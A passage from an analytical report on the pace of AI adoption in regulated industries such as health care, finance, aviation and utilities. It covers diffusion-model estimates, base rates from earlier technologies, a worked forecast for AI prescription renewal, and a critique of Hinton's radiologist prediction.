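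Cruise lost its permission within three months. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it judged that the company had misrepresented the accident. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Waymo kept its permits and by April 2025 was selling more than 250,000 rides a week.

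That was still very little compared with ordinary taxis and ride-hailing. Uber alone arranged about 230 million trips a week worldwide in early 2025, roughly 900 for every Waymo ride. So although robotaxis are near the top of the scale of delegated authority, they were still near the bottom of the S-curve.

### Control rooms, cockpits and reactors

Grid operators have used machine learning for years to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar farms. Conventional software then uses the forecasts to schedule power plants, and operators supervise the result. A forecast error can be expensive, but other power plants can make up the difference. A model that switched lines by itself could cause a blackout, and protective relays already do the fastest switching under rules that engineers can check.

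Aviation authorities have been writing rules for AI before allowing much of it into the cockpit. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency divides AI systems into those that assist people, those that work in a team with them and those that act with little or no supervision. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covered only the first two. That year the FAA published a plan that starts with lower-risk uses and separates models that stop learning before certification from those that keep changing in service. The latter are harder to certify because evidence about one version may not apply to a later one.

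Aviation regulators will certify a system that acts alone if engineers can show how it behaves. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first certified in 2020, uses conventional software to choose an airport, radio air traffic control and land a small aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated. In December 2025 it landed a plane near Denver in what Garmin described as its first complete use in a real emergency.

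Nuclear plants have begun using generative AI to search documents. Pacific Gas and Electric announced in November 2024 that it would install such a system at Diablo Canyon, its plant in California, to help staff find information in a huge archive of technical and regulatory records. The system runs on computers at the site and isn't connected to the reactor's controls, so a wrong answer can mislead an engineer but can't directly affect the reactor.

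### Unapproved use

Official counts miss employees who use AI without telling their employer. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow AI", meaning AI that people use outside their organisation's controls. Between December 2025 and April 2026, they interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian organisations that run communications, energy or water services.

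Managers at 26 of the 27 organisations reported shadow AI, meaning staff use of AI tools the organisation hadn't approved. The exception had blocked unapproved tools early and thoroughly. One manager guessed that 80% or 90% of staff used shadow AI, and another admitted using it to prepare a technical report. Users included operational staff and administrators with special access to computer systems. Giving staff an approved tool didn't end the practice.

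These are managers' guesses about behaviour that employees have some reason to hide, so the 80% or 90% isn't a measurement. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues also recruited through professional networks, and managers already worried about AI may have been more willing to talk. But that bias could hardly produce 26 organisations out of 27 if the practice were rare.

American figures point to a smaller gap. In the Census Bureau's survey, 17.9% of businesses said they had used AI, while 22.6% said their employees had used it for work tasks. Part of that difference arises because the first question covered two weeks and the second covered six months. Both figures also depend on what the person filling in the form knew. Allen doubts that hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys of firms and surveys of workers, because so many executives now report using AI openly. That argument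 is weaker for a water company that has banned chatbots than for a typical American office.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no sign that anyone was using shadow AI as an agent or for a safety-critical function. Staff typed in questions and decided what to do with the answers. But the researchers did find three ways the practice weakened security. Staff could send confidential data outside the organisation, suppliers could add AI features to approved software without anyone assessing them, and the organisation could lose the records needed to investigate an accident.

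The last of these also affects how much authority AI appears to have. If an engineer copies a chatbot's recommendation into a maintenance plan and a supervisor signs it, the records show two people making a decision. Neither a survey of deployed agents nor a regulator's list of approved systems would include the chatbot. The managers interviewed by Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues reported no major incident from such use.

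## Is AI spreading through these industries faster than anything before it?

Anthropic's claim of "unprecedented adoption speed" is about the whole economy, so it may not hold for hospitals, banks and power companies. Doctors have taken up AI faster than they took up electronic records, but hospitals, other health care businesses and financial firms are adopting it no faster than some earlier technologies. Few of these organizations let AI act alone.

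### The claim at its strongest

Appel and colleagues compare AI with three earlier technologies. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread from American cities to farm households. The personal computer took 20 years from its first mass-market model to reach most homes. The internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. They attribute AI's speed to its being useful, easy to use and able to run on equipment people already have.

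The internet comparison comes from *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), which provides the best evidence for the claim. In 1984, a government survey began asking Americans whether they used a computer for their job. In August and November 2024, the three economists asked more than 10,000 adults under 65 almost the same question online about generative AI.

Online surveys may attract people who like technology, but two checks suggest that this made little difference. In a second survey, run by a different company, 41% of adults used generative AI, compared with 40% in the first. The Pew Research Center, which recruits people by post and includes those without internet access, found that 27% had used ChatGPT by February 2024, compared with 29% in the economists' survey later that year.

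Bick and colleagues measure adoption from each technology's first mass-market product: the IBM PC in August 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in April 1995, and ChatGPT in November 2022. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT. Counting from 1977, when the Apple II and its rivals came out, would make computer adoption look slower.

Two years after ChatGPT's release, 39.6% of adults used generative AI at work or at home. The internet had reached about 20% after two years, and computers about 20% after three. But AI's lead over computers came almost entirely from use outside work, where the shares were 34% for AI and 5% for computers. At work, the shares were 27% for AI after two years and 25% for computers after three. A family in 1984 had to buy an expensive machine, whereas anyone with a phone could try ChatGPT for free.

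In an October 2025 revision of the study, Bick and colleagues raised the overall share for late 2024 to 45%, but still wrote that AI had spread at work "as fast as" the computer. In the final version, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, published in *Management Science* in 2026, they kept the same share but changed the wording to "faster". Their quarterly estimates support the change. According to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, 33% of employed adults used generative AI for work in the third quarter of 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out.

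The logistic formula separates how steeply adoption rises from how quickly it started. Computer use at work rose from 25% in 1984 to 46% in 1993, which implies that going from 10% to 90% would take about 42 years. Generative AI use rose from 33% in mid-2024 to 45% in spring 2026, which implies about 15 years. So AI adoption has also been rising more steeply than computer adoption did.

AI's advantage over the internet came mostly from its early lead, as its use has since grown only slightly faster. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that overall use of generative AI rose by ten percentage points in a year to 54.6%, which implies that going from 10% to 90% adoption would take about 11 years. Internet use rose from about 20% to 60% in five years, which implies about 12 years for the same climb.

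### Hospitals, health care businesses and financial firms

The same formula allows a comparison with electronic health records. The share of American hospitals with a basic EHR rose from 9.4% in 2008 to 83.8% in 2015, so the steepness of the curve is

b = [ln(0.838/0.162) − ln(0.094/0.906)] / 7 = (1.643 + 2.266) / 7 = 0.558 a year

The 10–90 time is 4.39/0.558, or 7.9 years, close to the eight or so that hospitals actually took.

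The table applies this calculation to AI. The readings for American businesses come from the Census Bureau's survey, compiled by Kent Applied. The fitted rows use a straight line through the log-odds of all 24 readings between November 2025 and early October 2026.

| Who adopted what | First share | Last share | 10–90 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hospitals, basic EHR | 9.4% (2008) | 83.8% (2015) | 7.9 years |
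| US health care businesses, AI, first and last readings | 18.1% (16 November 2025) | 27.6% (4 October 2026) | 7.1 years |
| US health care businesses, AI, second and second-to-last readings | 21.4% (30 November 2025) | 24.8% (20 September 2026) | 18.5 years |
| US health care businesses, AI, fitted | – | – | 11.3 years |
| All US businesses, AI, first and last readings | 17.3% (16 November 2025) | 24.6% (4 October 2026) | 8.7 years |
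| All US businesses, AI, fitted | – | – | 8.8 years |
| UK financial firms, AI | 58% (2022) | 86% (2026) | 11.8 years |
| US hospitals, predictive AI | 66% (2023) | 71% (2024) | 19 years |

Moving each end of the health care series by two weeks changes the estimate from 7.1 years to 18.5, because one or two unusual readings can outweigh the trend in a series shorter than a year. The fitted figure of 11.3 years is better because it uses every reading, but its 95% range is still about 9 to 16 years, assuming the errors in different surveys are independent.

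Since 19 October 2026, because of a presidential order, the Bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI". Willison points out that the form explains the new term, but the new wording may still change some answers, so later readings may not be directly comparable with earlier ones.

The estimate for all American businesses is more dependable because the larger sample makes the readings less erratic. The Bureau's older, narrower question gives a similar result. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, which implies a 10–90 time of eight to nine years. The change in wording greatly raised the measured level of adoption but left its pace about the same.

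AI use in American finance has changed too little to calculate how fast it is spreading. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, neither firms' current use nor the use they expected within six months had changed significantly by May 2026.

The British estimate covers four years but has other problems. Different firms answered each survey, and Whittaker (2026) notes that answering was voluntary, so firms with AI to report may have been more willing to take part. Even if the 196 respondents in 2026 were a random sample, the true share that year could be between about 81% and 91%, and the 10–90 time could be between 9 and 16 years even if the 2022 figure were exact.

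All the estimates in the table also assume that every firm will eventually use AI. If only 90% of firms in British finance ever do, the 10–90 time falls from 11.8 years to 7.1. A ceiling below 100% is plausible, at least for businesses in general. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, only a net 4% of firms expected to start using AI over the next three years.

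The ceiling affects the estimate for American health care less, because adoption there is still low. Twelve-week averages of adoption rose from 20.7% to 25.0%, which implies an estimate of 12.4 years if every business eventually uses AI and 8.7 years if only half do.

FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses were paying for AI by September 2026, about twice the share that told the Census Bureau they had used it in the previous two weeks. Some businesses may pay for software they seldom use, but the gap is so wide that the two sources probably cover different kinds of business.

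These estimates don't support the claim that organisations are adopting AI at record speed. AI is probably spreading through health care businesses more slowly than basic EHRs spread through hospitals, although the ranges nearly overlap. The threshold for adoption is also lower for AI, since a business counts as a user if it used AI once in two weeks, while a hospital needed ten working functions to count as having a basic EHR.

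In AI's favour, the HITECH payments sped up hospitals' adoption of electronic health records. At their pace before the payments, hospitals would have taken 15 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. AI is spreading through health care businesses a little faster than that, with no comparable subsidy.

AI compares less favourably with earlier technology when both are measured in hospitals. The share of hospitals with predictive AI rose by five percentage points in a year, while the share with a certified electronic health record rose by 13 points in the year after it reached 72%. One year's change is weak evidence, and predictive AI is an older technology than chatbots. But railroads and airlines also moved faster under mandates. Positive train control and collision avoidance each took less than five years to go from 10% to 90% adoption.

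### Individual doctors and other workers

The claim is more convincing for individual professionals. The share of American doctors using some form of AI rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, which implies that going from 10% to 90% would take under four years. Electronic health records took more than 17 years to spread that far among office-based doctors, and electronic prescribing took about seven, even with Medicare bonuses and penalties to encourage it.

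That estimate relies on two surveys a year apart, and "some form of AI" covers many products. A doctor could start using AI to tidy up dictated notes without asking anyone, but buying an EHR meant replacing the practice's files. In the same years, the share of doctors who had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12%. The formula gives a 10–90 time of 45 years for that use, but a one-point change is too small to distinguish from no change. Doctors have taken up AI for paperwork at what may be record speed, but there is no sign of the same speed in diagnosis.

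AI use has risen more slowly among employees in general. In the Gallup poll that Appel and colleagues cite, the share using AI at work doubled to 40% in two years. That pace implies nine years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, slightly longer than hospitals took with basic EHRs.

AI use also isn't clearly growing fastest in the regulated industries. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) shows that workers in finance and professional services use generative AI most, but that growth over the previous year was strongest in manufacturing.

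### How much of the work

Bick and colleagues also estimated what share of all American work hours involves generative AI. They asked people who used it for their job how many days they had used it in the previous week and for how long each day. About a third had used it every working day, and 14% hadn't used it at all that week. On the days they used it, about a third spent an hour or more with it and a fifth spent less than 15 minutes. Because people answered in ranges, the estimate is also a range. It was 1% to 5% in the early version of the study and 1% to 7% in the final one.

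In more recent figures from the FRED Blog, the share of hours assisted by generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the time workers said they saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% of hours. That is rapid growth, but AI still assists with less than 10% of working time. Any 10–90 time for this measure would be a guess, because nobody knows what share of hours AI will eventually assist.

Some older technologies took over particular tasks quickly. Automated underwriting handled about 60% of eligible mortgages within six years. Comparing that figure with 6.3% of all working time would be unfair, because the software was built for one job.

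A fairer comparison is with AI note-taking, which doctors in the Los Angeles trial used in only about three in ten visits. But the trial measured use shortly after doctors received the software, and use may have grown since.

Across the economy, AI adoption is still at an early stage for most tasks. In their 2026 paper on what workers use AI for, Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow". Workers use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of those occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use it. About nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

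AI use in British finance is also wide but shallow. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly important to the business, down from 16% in 2024. The number of these systems still rose, so the total must have more than doubled, although part of that increase could reflect the change in respondents. Nearly half of the firms had ten or fewer AI systems, and the ten firms with the most had 43% of the total.

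Most of the growth in British finance has therefore been in less important systems, and much of it in a few firms. Operations and IT accounted for 31% of systems in 2026, up from 22% two years earlier, and no other area had more than 11%. Depth of use has not grown as fast for AI as it did for mortgage software, and nobody has measured it well enough in hospitals or banks to say more.

### Authority to act alone

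Regulated industries have sometimes delegated decisions to software quickly, as the mortgage industry did with automated underwriting.

AI has nothing comparable in finance yet. Most British firms already have AI agents, and DIGIT reports that another 14% planned to add their first within a year. But hardly any had given their agents broad autonomy. Even if firms carry out all their plans, adoption of the most sensitive uses, such as executing trades or initiating payments, will still be below 10% in autumn 2027, so their 10–90 time will not have begun.

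Agents that communicate with customers automatically could spread much faster. If firms carry out their plans, the share using them will rise from 16% to 34% in a year, which implies that going from 10% to 90% of firms would take between four and five years. But firms often fall behind their plans, and answering a customer's question usually carries less risk than moving the customer's money.

In medicine, the autonomous eye test IDx-DR was still uncommon after five years on the market. Mammography software, which only advised doctors, had spread much further in a similar time after Medicare raised payments for it.

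Anthropic's data seem to show much more delegation, though much of the business use through its API was coding. The API lets a firm's own software send requests to Claude, and Appel and colleagues classified 77% of this use as automation, compared with about half of ordinary chatbot conversations. The 77% figure, like the one for "directive" conversations, doesn't show whether anyone checked the results. So there is no evidence that AI is gaining authority in regulated industries at record speed, and early figures from finance and medicine suggest that it is gaining authority more slowly than mortgage software did.

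### Clocks that start before ChatGPT

AI's short take-off lag is the best argument that its spread is unprecedented. The line fitted to the Census readings for health care passes 10% adoption in about November 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. Hospitals took more than 35 years to reach 10% with basic electronic health records, and railroads took ten years to reach it with positive train control, even though a law required them to install it.

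The lag is short only if it is measured from ChatGPT's release. Banks and hospitals had already used machine learning and similar statistical models for decades. The mortgage underwriting software Loan Prospector dates from 1995, and the first approved mammography software from 1998. Measured from 1998, AI took about 25 years to reach 10% of health care businesses.

Machine learning was spreading through British finance well before ChatGPT. Regulators began surveying firms about it in 2019, and a 2022 survey, published the month before ChatGPT's release, found that 58% were already using it. Extending the curve backwards from the 2022 and 2026 figures suggests that adoption reached 10% in roughly 2016, some two decades after Loan Prospector.

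The starting date for measuring AI's spread should depend on the use. ChatGPT's release is a reasonable start for drafting letters, summarising documents and writing code, because earlier software did these jobs poorly or not at all. Measured from then, early adoption of AI in health care was exceptionally fast. For judging credit risk or finding tumours on scans, measurement should start in the 1990s, when lenders and hospitals could first buy software for those jobs.

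## What base rates follow, and how good are forecasts made from them?

Half of American hospitals had a basic electronic health record (EHR) less than four years after Congress passed the HITECH Act, but more than 35 years after the first such systems appeared. Either figure could serve as a base rate, but they lead to very different forecasts. It is therefore safer to estimate the wait before adoption starts separately from the speed of adoption afterwards.

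The table does this for 16 technologies. Take-off lags run from first sale or approval or, for mandated systems, from the law or rule.

| Technology | Take-off lag (years) | 10–90 time (years) | Main regulatory pressure | Old hardware replaced? | Advises or acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage software | under 3 | under 6 | None comparable to the FDA's | No | Acts on clear cases |
| Mammography CAD | about 4 | just under 8 | Approval, then payment | No | Advises |
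| Surgical robot | 3 to 4 | about 8 | Approval | No | Neither: copies the surgeon |
| Hospital EHR (basic) | over 35 | about 8 | Payment | No, paper | Advises |
| Doctors' EHR (any) | unknown | over 17 | Payment | No, paper | Advises |
| Electronic prescribing | unknown | about 7 | Payment, then penalties | No | Neither: sends orders |
| Smart meters | unknown | about 9 (projected) | Grants, price control | Yes | Neither: measures |
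| Positive train control | 10 | at most 2 | Mandate | No, added | Acts |
| TCAS II | unknown | under 5 | Mandate | No, added | Advises |
| ADS-B Out (airlines) | about 6 | about 4.5 | Mandate | No, added | Neither: informs |
| Digital relays | about 10 to 13 | about 24 | Price control | Yes | Acts |
| Digital reactor protection (US) | over 25 | unknown | Licence for each plant | Yes | Acts |
| IDx-DR eye test | over 5 | unknown | Approval | No | Acts |
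| Sedasys | never reached 10% | none | Approval | No | Acts under supervision |
| Dynamic line rating | never reached 10% | none | Price control | No | Advises |
| IEC 61850 (North America) | unknown | stalled near 20% | Price control | unknown | Neither: a data standard |

The relay figures are estimates. They combine a 30-year equipment life with a halfway point 22 to 25 years after the first sale.

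The median time from 10% to 90% adoption is about eight years across the eleven technologies for which that time is known or can at least be bounded. So regulated industries have often moved quickly once adoption reached 10%. The take-off lag is usually at least as long as the climb from 10% to 50%.

### Reference classes

The cases fall into four rough classes.

| Reference class | Cases | Take-off lag | 10–90 time | Passed 50% |
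|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought for the buyer's own gain | Mortgage software, CAD, surgical robot | up to 4 years | 6 to 8 years | 3 of 3 |
| Paid for or required by government | Both kinds of EHR, electronic prescribing, smart meters, three transport systems | 6 to over 35 years | 2 to over 17 years | 7 of 7 |
| Replacing safety equipment that still works | Relays, reactor protection | 10 to over 25 years | about 24 years, or unknown | 1 of 2 |
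| Little gain for the buyer | IDx-DR, Sedasys, dynamic line rating, IEC 61850 | over 5 years, or never | unknown | 0 of 4 |

The last column is too neat to use as a forecast, because a forecaster has to assign a new technology to a class before knowing how it turned out, and will get some wrong. In hindsight, hospitals gained little from Sedasys, but its manufacturer expected otherwise. Dynamic line rating also looked profitable in theory. The list leaves out most failures, too, because few people recorded them.

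Adoption was slower in a far larger sample. In *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic curves to the yearly adoption of 130 technologies in 228 countries and kept 1,750 good fits. By the usual formula, the median steepness of 0.16 gives a 10–90 time of 27.5 years.

They also report the median steepness for different kinds of technology. The formula turns these into years:

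| Kind of technology | Median steepness | 10–90 time |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 0.26 | 17 years |
| Infrastructure | 0.08 | 55 years |
| Simple | 0.19 | 23 years |
| Complex | 0.12 | 37 years |
| Standardised | 0.19 | 23 years |
| Customised for each buyer | 0.11 | 40 years |
| Replaces an existing technology | 0.13 | 34 years |
| Doesn't replace one | 0.22 | 20 years |

The American cases fit this pattern. Digital reactor protection is complex and customised, and it replaces existing equipment, while CAD was a standard product that hospitals added to what they had.

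The speeds differ, however. Nine of the 11 American cases rose more steeply than three-quarters of the digital technologies in the international sample. The age of the technologies probably explains much of the difference. Half of the series with a known date are for technologies first sold in 1887 or earlier, and Greene and colleagues found that newer technologies spread faster. For the newest technologies, first sold in 2011, the median 10–90 time was 7.2 years, close to the American median of eight years. Subsidies and mandates also sped up adoption in most of the American cases.

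The researchers dropped any curve with a steepness above 1, which they considered implausible, and so excluded every 10–90 time under 4.4 years. This filter would have excluded positive train control. Mandates can produce jumps in adoption that a study of this kind treats as errors.

Two of the study's results are reasons not to rely on a closely matched reference class. First, cheaper, smaller and shorter-lived technologies generally spread faster, but this pattern doesn't hold among technologies that mainly firms adopt, which is the group that matters for hospitals and power companies. Second, no combination of characteristics, such as size, complexity, age and country, explained more than 32% of the variation in speed. Policy may explain some of the rest, but the study couldn't test this because nobody has assembled records of the relevant laws for so many technologies and countries.

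### From base rates to a date

The base rates can be combined into a forecast of when half of an industry will use a technology:

Years to 50% = A + L + D/2

Here A is the approval lag (the years until the law allows the use), L is the take-off lag, and D is the 10–90 time. Half of D is enough because a logistic curve takes as long to go from 10% to 50% as from 50% to 90%.

The formula applies only to technologies that spread, so a forecast needs a separate estimate of the chance that the technology ever reaches 50% adoption.

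As an example, we could forecast when half of American hospitals will let an AI system renew some prescriptions without a clinician approving each one. A hospital counts once any of its clinics does this for at least one class of drug. Utah has allowed one company's software to renew prescriptions this way since January 2026, in a trial that doesn't depend on hospitals.

| Component | Low | Middle | High |
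|---|---|---|---|
| Approval lag | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| Take-off lag | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |
| Half the 10–90 time | 3 years | 4 years | 9 years |
| Total | 8 years | 15 years | 31 years |
| Date, counting from the end of 2026 | 2034 | 2041 | 2057 |

The approval lag is the least certain part. Utah needed only an agreement with the company, and other states could do the same within two years. The middle value is about the time between Duke Energy's first application and its licence at Oconee. Ten years would be plausible if hospitals waited for a federal decision and then for states to change their licensing laws one by one.

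The low value for the take-off lag comes from surgical robots, and the high value comes from digital relays. The middle value is close to the lag for ADS-B. IDx-DR had not taken off after five years. The three speeds are those of mortgage software, hospital records and doctors' records.

Adding up the low values describes a world in which everything goes quickly. If each low value had a one-in-ten chance of being reached and the three were independent, all three would occur together only once in 1,000 cases. For independent delays, a better approximation is to square the gaps between the middle and low values, add them and take the square root:

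√(3² + 3² + 1²) = 4.4 years

The same calculation for the high values gives √(5² + 6² + 5²) = 9.3 years. The range then narrows from 8–31 years to about 11–24 years, which puts adoption between 2037 and 2051. But the delays are probably linked, since a serious accident would make both regulators and hospitals more cautious, so the true range should be wider than 11–24 years but narrower than 8–31.

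Eleven of the 16 technologies on the list have passed 50% adoption, including smart meters, which did so after the 2012 count. An estimate based on the whole list would put the chance that hospitals ever reach 50% at 69%. But most of the eleven did not take over decisions that people had been making. Relays and reactor protection act without human input, but so did the equipment they replaced.

Only four of the 16 technologies took over a decision that a person had been making. Mortgage software and positive train control passed 50% adoption, while Sedasys failed and IDx-DR was still rare when last measured. Two out of four suggests that such a technology has a 50% chance of passing that threshold, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 93%.

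If hospitals do get halfway, there is about an even chance that they will do so by the middle date, the end of 2041. If the chance that they ever get halfway is 50%, the chance that they do so by that date is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. If it is 69%, the chance by that date is 34%. A forecast based only on successful technologies would give 50%, because it would ignore the possibility that hospitals never get halfway.

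### How the reference class changes the answer

The middle values came from several classes. The dates spread much more widely when both the lag and the speed come from one case at a time and the approval lag stays at five years.

| Case used as the guide | Years from approval to 50% | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital EHRs, counted from the HITECH Act | about 3.5 | 2035 |
| Mortgage software | under 6 | before 2038 |
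| CAD and surgical robots | about 8 | 2039 |
| Positive train control | about 11 | 2042 |
| Digital relays | 22 to 25 | 2053 to 2056 |
| Hospital EHRs, counted from the first systems | over 39 | after 2070 |
| Sedasys | never | none |

The earliest and latest dates both come from hospital records. Those records would be a good guide to the earliest date only if Congress paid hospitals to renew prescriptions with AI, which it has no obvious reason to do.

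Relays are a poor guide to how fast hospitals would adopt the software, and CAD and surgical robots are better ones, because no hospital would have to scrap working equipment. Nearly all hospitals already have the record systems that handle renewals, and a supplier could add the software to them.

These earlier cases are worse guides to the chance of success. A radiologist still read every mammogram with CAD, whereas a hospital that let software renew prescriptions would have to answer for decisions that none of its staff had made. IDx-DR is closer to prescription renewal in that respect. But many doctors would be glad to lose the paperwork of renewals, while Sedasys threatened work that anaesthetists were paid for.

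One way to check these classes is to forecast one past case from another. The curve through CAD's two recorded shares reaches half of screening mammograms about eight years after FDA approval. Surgical robots were cleared for prostate removal in 2001, so the same lag predicts that they would reach 50% in 2009. The curve for robots passes 50% in late 2008. For IDx-DR, the CAD record predicts about 10% adoption by 2022, but the test was still rare in mid-2023. The class therefore predicted the timing of one product's success to within about a year, but did not predict that another product would barely sell.

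### The Bass model and doctors' records

Forecasts made before the outcome was known are a harder test. Several exist for EHR adoption, and two of those covering doctors used the Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969 to predict sales of consumer goods.

The Bass model adds one term to the logistic curve's hazard rate, the chance that an organisation without the technology adopts it in a given year:

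h(t) = p + q × F(t)

The coefficient q measures imitation, which grows with F(t), the share that has already adopted. The coefficient p covers outside influences, such as advertising or a government campaign, that work even when nobody else has the product. If p is zero, the model becomes the logistic curve.

Suppose that p is 0.01 and q is 0.5. In the first year, 1% of potential users adopt. By the time half of them have the technology, 26% of the rest adopt each year. The number of new adopters peaks after

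t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

which is 7.7 years in this case. Unlike the logistic curve, the Bass model starts from zero users, so it includes the early wait as well as the later climb.

Ford, Menachemi and Phillips (2006), in *Predicting the Adoption of Electronic Health Records by Physicians*, used the Bass diffusion model to judge President George W. Bush's 2004 goal of electronic records nationwide within ten years. They looked at practices with ten or fewer doctors, where they expected adoption to be slowest. From six surveys they obtained an adoption figure for each year from 2001 to 2003; the 2003 figure was 18.3%. They then used a spreadsheet to search for values of the model's parameters, p and q, that matched all three figures to within half a percentage point.

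The imitation coefficient was lower than earlier researchers had found for ultrasound (0.51) and mammography (0.74). The model predicted that adoption would level off in about 2024, at 90% in the best estimate, 95% in the optimistic one and 87% in the conservative one. Ford and colleagues concluded that doctors would miss the 2014 goal.

They were right about that, and their prediction for 2024 was also close. That year, 95% of all office-based doctors had some kind of EHR, though the share in small practices may have been lower. Adoption was faster than the forecasts of the time implied. A 2009 update by Ford and other colleagues, with data up to 2008, predicted that 47% of doctors in small practices would have an EHR by 2014. In 2014, 83% of all office-based doctors had one.

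Ford and colleagues had warned in 2006 that adoption might advance in sudden leaps, and that its pace was unlikely to change without significant incentives. HITECH changed the incentives after the forecast, but that can explain only part of the miss. ONC found that 21% of office-based doctors had some kind of EHR in 2004 and 42% in 2008, both before the law. A logistic curve through those two points reaches 76.5% in 2014, only about six points below the actual figure.

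Most of the gap must therefore have another cause. Small practices did lag behind large ones, so a forecast for them should have been lower. There were also only three readings, so almost any S-curve with two adjustable coefficients would have fitted them well. The range of 87% to 95% came from disagreement among the surveys and did not account for policy changes or errors in the model.

A Bass model fitted after the event can also mislead by attributing the effect of a subsidy to imitation. *Adoption of Electronic Health Records (EHRs) in China* fitted the model to hospitals in China and the United States and found a much larger imitation coefficient in the United States, 57 times as large in one comparison. The American data covered 2008 to 2017, and HITECH subsidy payments began in 2011. The model holds p constant, so a subsidy that starts partway through the period tends to raise the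 imitation coefficient instead. The American coefficient is therefore not a reliable measure of how much hospitals copy each other, and it would be a mistake to use it to forecast adoption of a technology without a subsidy.

### Other forecasts of the same outcome

Blavin and Buntin (2013), in *Forecasting the Use of Electronic Health Records*, list several competing forecasts and add one from a panel of experts.

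| Forecast | Made in | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Blumenthal, a health policy researcher | 2006 | About half of doctors by 2014 | 83% any EHR, 51% basic |
| Update by Ford and others | 2009 | 47% in small practices by 2014 | 83% any EHR, 51% basic (all practices) |
| Congressional Budget Office, with HITECH | 2009 | 85% by 2014 | 83% any EHR, 51% basic |
| Congressional Budget Office, without HITECH | 2009 | 40% by 2014 | Can't be observed |
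| Panel of 18 experts | 2010 | About 60% basic by 2015 | 54% basic |

Blumenthal's forecast, which Reichard (2006) reported, assumed that adoption would continue at the same rate. Its accuracy depends on what counts as an EHR. It was almost exactly right for basic systems but 33 points too low for systems of any kind. The Budget Office's forecast has the opposite problem.

Forecasts are harder to score when an agency changes what it counts. ONC's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* shows the share of hospitals rising from 59% in 2013 to 97% in 2014, because the office switched from counting basic systems to counting certified ones. A forecast of 76% for 2014 would look far too low on that chart, although 75.5% of hospitals had a basic EHR that year. Forecasters should specify which survey question will be used to score an AI forecast, though the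 agency may still change the wording.

The panel forecast well. The 18 experts met for two days in November 2010. Each made forecasts privately, saw an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, discussed it with the others and then forecast again. The average forecasts for "meaningful use", the standard doctors had to meet for Medicare payments, fell from the first round to the second.

The experts gave separate forecasts for three groups of doctors. Weighting these by group size gives 36% of doctors with at least a basic EHR in 2012 and 60% in 2015. The actual shares were 40% and 54%. Individual experts were much less reliable. For doctors in small primary care practices in 2015, their forecasts ranged from 30% to 85%.

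The panel had advantages over what Ford and his colleagues had in 2006. The experts knew about the HITECH payments, started from a better survey, and were forecasting only two to five years ahead. Their success is evidence that averaging informed opinions works for forecasts over short periods, but it provides little evidence about 15-year forecasts.

For hospitals, missing the policy change led to a large forecast error. A logistic curve through the shares for 2008 and 2010 passes 50% in late 2015, nearly six years after the second reading. Hospitals reached 50% in 2012, in less than half that time. An estimate by David Dranove and colleagues, described in The Incidental Economist's *What did the HITECH Act do?*, suggests that the law had some effect almost at once. In 2011, 77% of independent hospitals had at least one of two advanced record functions, and an estimated 67% would have had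 one without HITECH.

Forecasters who knew about a subsidy would still have had to judge its effect. In 2005, two groups of researchers simulated a 50% subsidy for doctors' records, assuming that a 10% price cut would raise demand by 5%. According to Blavin and Buntin, the simulated effect was only modest. That result was a reasonable guide to doctors, whose adoption of systems of any kind ended up only a little above its earlier trend, but it would have been a poor guide to hospitals.

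An error of this size matters for the prescription example. In the middle case, if a new payment rule more than halved the ten years after approval, hospitals would reach 50% by about 2036 instead of 2041.

### Geoffrey Hinton and the radiologists

The best-known forecast about AI in a regulated profession came from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

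American hospitals kept hiring radiologists. The Mayo Clinic had more than 400 in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, and American residency programmes offered a record number of radiology places in 2025. Hinton said that year that he had been speaking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The forecast combined a claim about what software would be able to do with advice about jobs, but left out the steps in between, such as approval and adoption. Even if software had outperformed radiologists at every kind of scan in 2021, as forecast, and had faced no approval lag, it would not have been used on half of scans until about 2029, assuming the same take-off lag and speed of adoption as CAD. Software that replaced the radiologist, instead of advising one as CAD did, would also have needed permission to diagnose alone, which the FDA has given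 to very few products.

The advice was also risky because training a radiologist takes about five years after medical school. If residency programmes had stopped admitting doctors in 2017, hospitals would have begun to run short of new radiologists in 2022, long before software could have taken over their work according to the formula.

### Current expert forecasts

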